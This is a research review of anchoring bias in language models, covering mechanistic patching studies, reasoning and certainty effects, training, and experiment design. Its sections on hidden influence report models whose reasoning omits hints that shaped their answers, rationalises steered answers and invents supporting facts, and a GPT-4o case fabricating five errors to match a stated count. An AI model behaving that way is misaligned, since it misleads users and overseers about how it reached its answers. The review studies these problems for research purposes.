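A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another to find out which ones affect the answer. Huang and colleagues used three runs:

1. The model answers an anchored question as usual, and the researchers record its activations.
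2. The researchers add random noise to the tokens they want to study, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This disrupts the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded activation. If the original answer becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model was using.

Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six comparison questions and four unrelated-number questions. In the comparison format, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" clearly affected the answer, but not much more than the subject of the question did. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had little effect. Unrelated numbers had a weaker effect than the subject. Nearly all the effects of the anchor tokens came before layer 16 of 32, so the researchers describe anchoring as shallow.

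The result shows that the model reads the anchor early, but not that the anchor's influence ends early. Layer by layer, later tokens, including the one from which the model starts its answer, collect information from earlier tokens. After that, restoring the anchor's own activation changes nothing, even if the anchor is still determining the answer. The noise also covered both the anchor and the subject of the question, so some activations may matter only because the model needs them to understand the question.

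In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman isolated the anchor's effect better. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, each with nine possible numbers, and put a sentence about a slot machine before the question. In the control version, they replaced the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same length, so any difference between the two versions comes from the number. They measured how much the anchor reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer equal to the anchor.

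They then looked for the connections inside the network that produced this effect. There are too many to patch one at a time, so they ranked them with a faster approximation. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections at their control values, set everything else to its anchored values, and measured how much of the original preference returned. Small sets of connections recovered most of it and did much better than sets of whole components. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend on routes between components, and there may be no single component that could be removed to eliminate it.

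The depth of the routes varied between models. In two Llama models, most of the effect came from the first half of the layers, which fits Huang and colleagues' result. In two Qwen models, it came mainly from the middle and later layers.

Within each model, low and high anchors used nearly the same layers and shared about two-thirds of their top connections. Connections chosen for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. They transferred less reliably between a model's base version, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the lost preference. The same number of connections, chosen by their rank in the instruction-tuned version, recovered only 29%. Connections for high anchors transferred better.

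Developers make reasoning models by training ordinary models further, so a map of the pathways in an ordinary model may not apply to the reasoning model. Nobody seems to have mapped these pathways in a model while it reasons about a numerical estimate.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) asked six small, older models questions such as what percentage of UN members are Asian countries, and measured the probability they gave each whole percentage from 0 to 100. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 typically raised the average answer by about 7 percentage points. The models wrote no text, so the anchor had changed these probabilities before any reasoning could begin.

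Valencia-Clavijo also calculated the anchor's contribution to the probabilities by adding it to every combination of the other parts of the prompt. In GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor often raised the average answer while its measured contribution fell. This can happen because the calculation averages over all 101 possible answers. An anchor that raises the probability of answering 60% and lowers that of answering 20% can shift the estimate a lot while its average contribution stays near zero. These results therefore add little to the evidence on where anchoring comes from, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

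#### Can later reasoning undo the early effect?

In models of this kind, the activations of earlier tokens stay fixed while the model writes more text. Reasoning can add information that outweighs the anchor, but the anchor's activations remain, and every new token can draw on them. This follows from how the models work, but how much a reasoning model draws on an anchor after a thousand tokens of reasoning is an open question.

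An anchor may survive reasoning because the model settles on an answer early and the reasoning only justifies it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, researchers could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the activations in the direction of a different answer, the model often switched to it, and sometimes invented facts to support it. If an anchor changes the same activations, the model might write a sensible-looking case for an anchored number.

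*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often move suddenly from tentative guesses to a stable answer, well before they stop reasoning. The steps after that point leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. If the same happens with numerical estimates, some of the extra reasoning comes too late to correct an anchored answer.

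However, a model may not have committed to an answer that researchers can predict early. On arithmetic tasks, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared what researchers could read from the activations with the answer the model would have given at each point in its reasoning. That answer changed a good deal and usually became reliably correct only near the end. Reasoning can therefore change the answer when there is a calculation to do. It may change an estimate less when there is no clear method, but none of these three studies tested numerical anchors.

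### Uncertainty leaves room for the anchor (measured as a correlation)

An anchor has less effect on a model that already strongly prefers one answer. Owusu and Feldman tested six models on 50 questions, each with nine possible answers. They defined a model's certainty on a question as the highest probability it gave to any answer when the prompt had no anchor. They then added an anchor and measured how much of the probability moved to different answers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

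Models with higher certainty moved less. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the share of probability that moved was about 0.04 lower. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty, so confidently wrong models resisted anchors about as well as confidently right ones. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

A simple calculation suggests why a model's accuracy might not affect its resistance to an anchor. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and an anchor multiplies the odds of one of them by 2.7. If the model gave that answer a probability of 50%, the anchor raises it to 73%. If the model gave it 5%, the anchor raises it to only about 12%. The uncertain model's probability shifts about three times as much, whichever answer is correct. These numbers are invented, but they show that confident models could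 resist anchors partly because the same change in odds moves their probabilities less.

When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models, they found almost no relationship between certainty and anchoring in the base versions. The relationship was clear in the versions with further training, which were either instruction-tuned or *distilled*, meaning trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A user could therefore treat low confidence as a warning sign of anchoring in a finished chatbot, but perhaps not in a base model.

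Owusu and Feldman suggest that certainty also matters within each base model, and that pooling the models hides this because their confidence scales differ. Their evidence is a separate regression for each model, which also fits a constant for every question. A model's certainty on a question is the same for the low and the high anchor, so the regression as described can't separate the effect of certainty from these constants. The pooled results don't have this problem.

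The distilled models had learned from a reasoning model, but they wrote no reasoning before the researchers scored the answers. The study is about how training changes a model's immediate preferences, and it doesn't show what happens when the model reasons first.

#### Reasoning that adds no knowledge

If uncertainty lets an anchor influence an answer, reasoning should help most when it narrows the range of plausible answers. A model estimating how much plastic packaging UK homes throw away could recall the number of households, estimate how much each one discards in a week, and multiply. It might not have used these facts in an immediate answer, even though they were already in its weights. The calculation gives it a reason to prefer one part of the range.

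Reasoning can also be long without reducing the model's uncertainty. A response might include the claims that packaging is common, that habits vary and that the total must be large. These claims are true but rule out almost nothing, so the model is about as uncertain as before and the anchor can influence its estimate about as much. This would explain why a long answer can be just as anchored as a short one, but it's a prediction from the correlation, and nobody has tested it directly.

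Owusu and Feldman measured certainty without an anchor in the prompt. A model that sees the anchor before reasoning may become more confident in a number that the anchor has already shifted, so higher confidence after reasoning is not evidence that the answer is free of the anchor.

An experimenter could test the idea by giving a model facts that narrow the range and checking whether its anchoring shift falls as its certainty rises. Huang and colleagues tried something close to this with a background-knowledge prompt, but the results were mixed and they didn't measure certainty.

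### Reasoning can use the anchor or leave it unmentioned (partly measured)

A model can also openly use the anchor in its written reasoning to reach an answer. The trace below is an invented example about the lake with a baseline answer of 240 islands. The model is told that a ticket machine printed the number 500, then asked how many islands the lake has.

> The ticket machine has nothing to do with the lake. Could there be 500 islands? That seems too many. 450 is still high for a lake of this size. 400 is possible, but probably a little too many. Around 360 sounds reasonable. Answer: 360.

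The model dismisses the number in the first sentence of its trace and then starts from it anyway. Suppose it finds anything from 200 to 360 plausible. It stops at 360 when it moves down from 500, and it would stop at 200 if it moved up from 100. This is the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman proposed for people. Neither trace contains a false statement for a review to catch. A trace could also go wrong in the way that selective accessibility predicts, with the model recalling only lakes famous for having many islands.

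A better trace, which need not be longer, would ignore 500 and start from other information, such as the lake's area and the usual number of islands per square kilometre.

#### Counting anchor mentions

Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on their SynAnchors questions relied on the anchor less often when the question didn't count as anchored. They infer that other information gradually dilutes the anchor's influence.

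The measure is a judgment about how the model used the anchor, although the researchers describe it as the share of reasoning texts that mention the anchor sufficiently. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to label each text "Anchor-Constrained" or "Anchor-Independent". For comparison questions, signs of constraint included adjusting up or down from the anchor and repeatedly checking candidate answers against it. A text could mention the anchor and still count as independent if the model worked out an answer first and used the anchor only as a check.

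The correlation doesn't show that reasoning dilutes the anchor, for several reasons:

- Knowledge could cause both results. If DeepSeek-R1 knows roughly how many trees the Amazon has, it has no need to discuss the anchor, and its answer won't shift much either.
- The influence could run the other way. A strong pull toward the anchor may be what makes the model write about it.
- The labels partly describe anchoring itself. A text that says "a bit below 500" and ends at 450 is constrained by definition, so it's no surprise that such texts go with anchored answers.
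- In the comparison format, the model has already said whether the answer is above or below the anchor. Some of the apparent constraint may be an effort to stay consistent with that reply.

To test dilution, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see how the answer changes. They could remove the sentences about the anchor, or keep them and add relevant facts, then let the model finish from there. In a related test, Kraishan made models restate the numbers in the prompt, which slightly reduced the shift.

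More reasoning can also give a model more chances to rely on irrelevant or misleading text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages to a wide range of tasks. Average scores fell by about 8% to 81%, depending on the model and the added text. With the added text, accuracy also declined as the reasoning got longer, and wrong answers were associated with more attention to the distracting text. Harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy. The distractions also weren't numerical anchors, but the results are consistent with a model spending its extra reasoning on the wrong part of the prompt.

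#### Influence without a mention

Anchored answers are harder to catch because a model's reasoning may not mention the anchor. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so greater length wasn't a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

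Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user were acknowledged 53.9% of the time, less often than most other kinds. These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same replies, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

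The final answer is even less informative than the reasoning about the hint's influence. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. Someone who reads only the explanation given with an estimate will often miss an influence that the model wrote about while thinking.

Models can also argue for a suggested answer as if they had found it themselves. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes this pattern and calls the reasoning "motivated" when the model would have answered differently without the hint. This definition fits anchoring well. The reasoning in the lake trace is motivated, because the model would have answered 240 without the ticket machine.

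However, searching the reasoning for "500" can miss real anchoring and flag answers that the number didn't affect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer even if it never names the hint. A model may also mention a hint only to compare it with its finished answer, in which case the hint may have had no influence.

Hints in multiple-choice questions are easier to study than anchors because a hint points to one option, so a switch to that option is easy to see. An anchor of 500 might move the answer from 240 to 360, but the shift can't be detected from the 360 alone. The published rates for hints can't be assumed to apply to anchors, and there seems to be no comparable count of how often an anchor shifts a number without appearing in the reasoning. For now, running the same question without the anchor is a much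 better check than reading the model's reasoning.

### Training on checkable problems may not teach models to discount a number (conjecture)

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely.

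This training could improve a model's calculation and still leave anchoring untouched, for two reasons. Most numbers in a maths problem are there to be used, so the model gets little practice in deciding which numbers to leave out. And many estimates have no definite answer to check. If nobody has counted the lake's islands, no program can mark 360 as wrong, so training never penalises the reasoning that started from 500.

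No published experiment has tested this explanation on anchoring, but studies of other tasks are relevant. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared rewards from a program that checks answers with rewards from a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies for quality. The checking program's rewards improved maths and code, but gains on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whichever prompts the researchers used for training. Further gains on those tasks required a reward model. This makes it plausible that skill on checkable problems doesn't automatically carry over to open estimates. But the models ran with thinking turned off, and writing better open-ended replies is a different skill from ignoring an irrelevant number.

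Lee and colleagues tested training more directly by including distracting text in the training problems. One version rewarded only correct answers, and another also rewarded the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B on tasks with two kinds of distraction.

| Extra training | Unrelated chat history | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
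| None | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Reward for correct answers | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers and for identifying useful information | 40.8 | 33.4 |

On these two tests, the reward for correct answers produced most of the improvement, although Lee and colleagues emphasise the benefit of the second reward. The first reward alone worked less well on a distilled Llama model, lowering its score with unrelated chat histories from 23.0 to 21.6, while the combined rewards raised it to 26.5. The Qwen results suggest that training on checkable problems can teach a model to disregard irrelevant text if the problems contain some. The weakness may therefore come less from checking answers than from the usual training problems, which rarely include an irrelevant number.

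Adding anchors to estimation questions with known answers seems an obvious remedy, but the choice of anchors would matter. Suppose a model's baseline answer is wrong by $e$, and it moves a fraction $k$ of the way from that answer to the anchor. If the anchors are correct on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-k)^2 e^2 + k^2 \sigma^2$$

This is smallest when

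$$k = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is above zero whenever the baseline is wrong. With a baseline error of 100 islands and anchors that vary by 200, the best value of $k$ is 0.2. A reward for accuracy would then teach the model to move a fifth of the way toward a supposedly irrelevant number, because the numbers really do contain information about the answer. Anchors set at equal distances above and below the true value have exactly this property. To teach a model to ignore irrelevant numbers, the training anchors would have to come from a source unrelated to the true value, such as the same random range for every question.

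The results for QwQ count somewhat against the conjecture. It was less influenced by high opening prices than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, so if its reasoning training caused the difference, that training did help against anchors. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same checkable problems, with irrelevant numbers added to the problems for only one copy. Researchers could then compare how far anchors shift each copy's estimates on questions that neither has seen. If the added numbers made no difference, the conjecture would probably be wrong.

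## How the type of anchor and the choice of test change the result

Anchoring results depend on what kind of number the prompt contains, how the prompt introduces it, and how researchers measure the shift in the model's answer. A remedy can therefore appear to work in one test but not in another.

AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, varies the first two. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into the prompt in several ways. Plausibility and relevance should be treated separately because a number can have one without the other. A randomly drawn 250 is a plausible number of islands for a lake but gives no information about how many the lake has. A manager's suggestion of $1,000 for a T-shirt is implausible, although the manager might know something about prices.

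Anchoring also depends on how the prompt presents the number. Huang and colleagues found that most models showed anchoring on fewer questions when the prompt included an unrelated number than when it asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number. A model's answer can shift much more when the prompt states the number as a fact.

### A number stated as a fact, measured in two ways

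*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* told models that a passage had "exactly" a certain number of errors and asked them to find them. The stated number was two above or two below the true count, so the two anchors were four apart. Dividing the gap between the answers under the two anchors by four gives an anchoring index. The study instead measures sensitivity as the distance between the answer and the baseline answer, divided by the true count.

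| Model | Anchoring index | Study's measure, low count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Among the four GPT and Claude models, GPT-5.4 is the least anchored on the index and by far the most anchored on the other measure. This is because its baseline answer was far above the true count, so it fell a long way when the prompt gave a low count. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost right when the prompt gave no count, so its answer moved little. Both models' answers ended up close to the number they were given.

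A prompt that stopped GPT-5.4 from overcounting would sharply lower the model's score on the study's measure, even if it still copied the stated number just as often.

The high index values may not reflect anchoring in the usual sense. Telling a model that a text has exactly six errors and asking it to find them is close to ordering it to list six. When GPT-4o was given a passage with four errors and no count, it reported one genuine mistake. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more, including four spaces that weren't in the text. The study doesn't separate anchoring from imitation or obedience, and a remedy for one might not work for the others.

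### One experiment run 2,430 ways

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured how much choices in the design and analysis of an anchoring experiment can change its conclusion. Vaccaro tested every combination of nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, three system prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive, or nothing), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor (comparative, embedded and incidental), and five questions. Vaccaro then analysed each combination with and without outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications (9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2).

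The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could choose among these specifications to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even pick three models from different families whose results all appeared to agree.

Vaccaro doesn't report how much of the spread comes from each choice, so we can't tell from the demonstration whether delivery mattered more than, for example, the model or the question. The demonstration is meant to illustrate the problem, and each specification covers only one model and one question.

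Some of the extreme values could be noise, which affects the index more when the anchors are close together, as they were in Jhang's experiment. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 40 and there are ten runs per anchor, the standard error of the index is 0.04 for anchors 400 apart but 0.45 for anchors 40 apart. In the second case, an index of −0.5 or 0.5 would not be unusual even if anchors had no effect.

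Other work suggests that prompt wording strongly affects the results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, which separated sampling error from the variation between different wordings of the same test. It reports that wording was the larger source of uncertainty for most biases. Many effects that were significant when each trial counted as a data point were no longer significant under a stricter test that counted each wording as one. A thousand runs of one prompt therefore give a precise estimate for that prompt, but the estimate may not apply to anchoring in general.

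This flexibility can make a useless remedy look effective when researchers test it where anchoring appears strongest, which is a natural choice because there is more to remove. Suppose the true index is 0.40 under all of 20 specifications, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.20. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.77 on average. If the researcher adds a useless remedy to that specification and runs it again, the index will probably fall back to about 0.40, and the remedy will seem to have removed almost half of the shift. The researcher can avoid this by measuring the no-remedy condition again alongside the remedy.

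### When following a number is reasonable

So far, a lower index has counted as an improvement. The main objection is that people often put numbers in prompts because the numbers are informative. If an expert expects a bridge to cost $40 million and the model would have said $25 million, the model should probably raise its estimate. A remedy that prevents this makes the model ignore evidence. The objection applies directly to the players' predictions in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*.

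Forecasting research shows how much weight an outside number can deserve. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared the forecasts of four language models with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
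|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The researchers blended the forecasts arithmetically, so the table shows how much weight the market price should have had, not how a model would use the price if it were in the prompt. But a model that moved its forecasts four-fifths of the way to the market price would have improved them, even though its anchoring index would be 0.8, twice Huang and colleagues' threshold for a clearly anchored question.

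The right weight is sometimes lower. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an automated forecasting system on two sets of questions. On one, the system was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price didn't improve its forecasts. On the other, the market was more accurate, but a blend with about a third of the weight on the system was better than either alone. So neither 0 nor 1 is the correct index for an informative anchor. The previous section's formula for the best pull gives 0.8 when a model's baseline is typically off by 100 and an unbiased expert's independent figure by 50.

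The objection also applies to some anchors that look irrelevant. In the comparison format, the model isn't told where the number came from, and a person who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords usually hasn't picked 2,500 at random. A model that assumed the number was informative would be right on Huang and colleagues' questions, because they set the anchors between half and twice the true value. If its baseline estimate were five times too high, moving toward either anchor would bring it closer to the truth. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* similarly notes that gpt-oss-120b nearly copied the anchor for invented quantities, a pattern that fits bias and rational use of the only available signal equally well.

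A model should not follow a number it has been told is random. A good remedy should therefore reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers without reducing the use of informative ones. Jhang measures this with *source selectivity*, the anchoring index for numbers attributed to a reliable source minus the index for the same numbers attributed to a random generator. A model that already knows the answer can reasonably ignore the numbers from both sources and will score about zero, so a low score does not always mean that the model fails to distinguish between sources.

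The reply is right about irrelevant numbers, but sometimes the user wants an independent estimate even though the number is good evidence, as when checking a builder's quote. Forecasts that will be pooled later also need to be independent. In *AIA Forecaster*, a system that had copied the market price would have added nothing to the blend. For these uses, the baseline answer is the right target, so the number should be withheld.

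### A remedy that lowers the index and raises the error

In an invented example, a park has 300 trees and a model's baseline answer is 240. In some runs, the prompt mentions a raffle ticket numbered 40 or 440. In others, it gives a gardener's estimate of 270 or 350. Without a remedy, the model's answer moves 40% of the way to the raffle number and 60% of the way to the gardener's estimate.

A blanket remedy tells the model to disregard any number it has been given. A selective remedy affects only the raffle numbers.

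| | No remedy | Blanket remedy | Selective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers after raffle tickets 40 and 440 | 160 and 320 | 230 and 250 | 230 and 250 |
| Index, raffle | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average error, raffle | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers after gardeners' 270 and 350 | 258 and 306 | 243 and 251 | 258 and 306 |
| Index, gardeners | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average error, gardeners | 24 | 53 | 24 |
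| Average error, all four | 52 | 56.5 | 42 |

The blanket remedy lowers both indexes by more than 80% but makes the answers less accurate overall. An experiment that used only raffle tickets could not distinguish the two remedies. One that used only gardeners and reported only the index would make the blanket remedy look better, even though it more than doubles the error in that case.

The blanket remedy reduces error by 20 trees on a raffle prompt, where the number is irrelevant, but increases it by 29 on a gardener prompt, where the number is relevant. It therefore reduces average error only if more than 29 / 49, or about 59%, of the numbers are irrelevant.

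### What a fair test needs

As the park example shows, a test needs both kinds of anchor and should report the error as well as the shift. The numbers also have to suit what the test measures. Jhang labelled the same numbers as random in some prompts and as expert figures in others, and both labels can't be true. The numbers were all within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, so they were informative even when they were labelled random. That is fine for measuring selectivity, but to measure accuracy, the random numbers should be drawn at random from the same range whatever the true value is, and the expert figures should have realistic errors.

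The test also needs a no-anchor condition, run both with and without the remedy, because a remedy can change the model's answers even when there is no anchor. Chain-of-thought prompting had this effect on GPT-4.1's grades.

Prompts with and without an anchor should also match in every other respect, because the words added with the anchor can affect the answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that seven of eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included revision details with a prior score. They caution that even comparing this prompt with one that mentions only the revision doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the full template added other details. The cleanest control keeps the whole sentence and removes only the number. The remedy needs a control too, such as a neutral sentence of the same length. If the remedy makes the model write more, the control should ask for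 about as much writing on something unrelated to the anchor.

With five anchor conditions (none, two random, two expert) and three prompts (plain, neutral sentence, remedy), each question has 15 versions. A hundred questions with ten runs of each version would take 15,000 calls per model.

A formula shows how best to divide the calls between questions and runs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by the distance between the anchors, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the remedy's true effect across questions, $n$ the number of runs per version and $Q$ the number of questions. The standard error of the average change in the index is

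$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 4s^2/n}{Q}}$$

The 4 is there because the change compares four averages, one for each anchor with and without the remedy. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $s = 0.3$, the 95% margin of error is:

| Questions | Runs per version | Calls for the four versions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 200 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.06 |

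Asking 500 questions once each is about as informative as asking 50 questions 100 times each, and it takes a tenth of the calls. But good questions are harder to get than calls, so in practice most experimenters will need both many questions and repeated calls.

The statistical test should be on the change in the index. Suppose the index is 0.30 without the remedy and 0.18 with it, each with a standard error of 0.12. If the two estimates are independent, the drop of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.17 and could easily be due to chance, even though the first estimate is significantly above zero and the second isn't.

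*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* provides a good example of this kind of test. The researchers tested whether telling a model the true number of errors improved its count more than its corrections. On 83 passages, the score for the count rose by 0.22 on average and the score for the corrections by only 0.04. They then resampled the passages with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the difference between the two changes each time. The difference was reliably above zero for five of the six models. An experimenter could test a remedy the same way, by resampling questions and recalculating the drop in the index for random numbers, the drop for expert figures, and the change in error.

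Experimenters should fix these choices before collecting data. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for discarding answers and the number of prompts tried in pilot runs. John Horton and colleagues have argued that registration achieves little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one. The reply is convincing for remedies, where a small change in wording may be the whole treatment. A researcher who can't justify a single wording can register several, with a rule for combining them, and report all the results.
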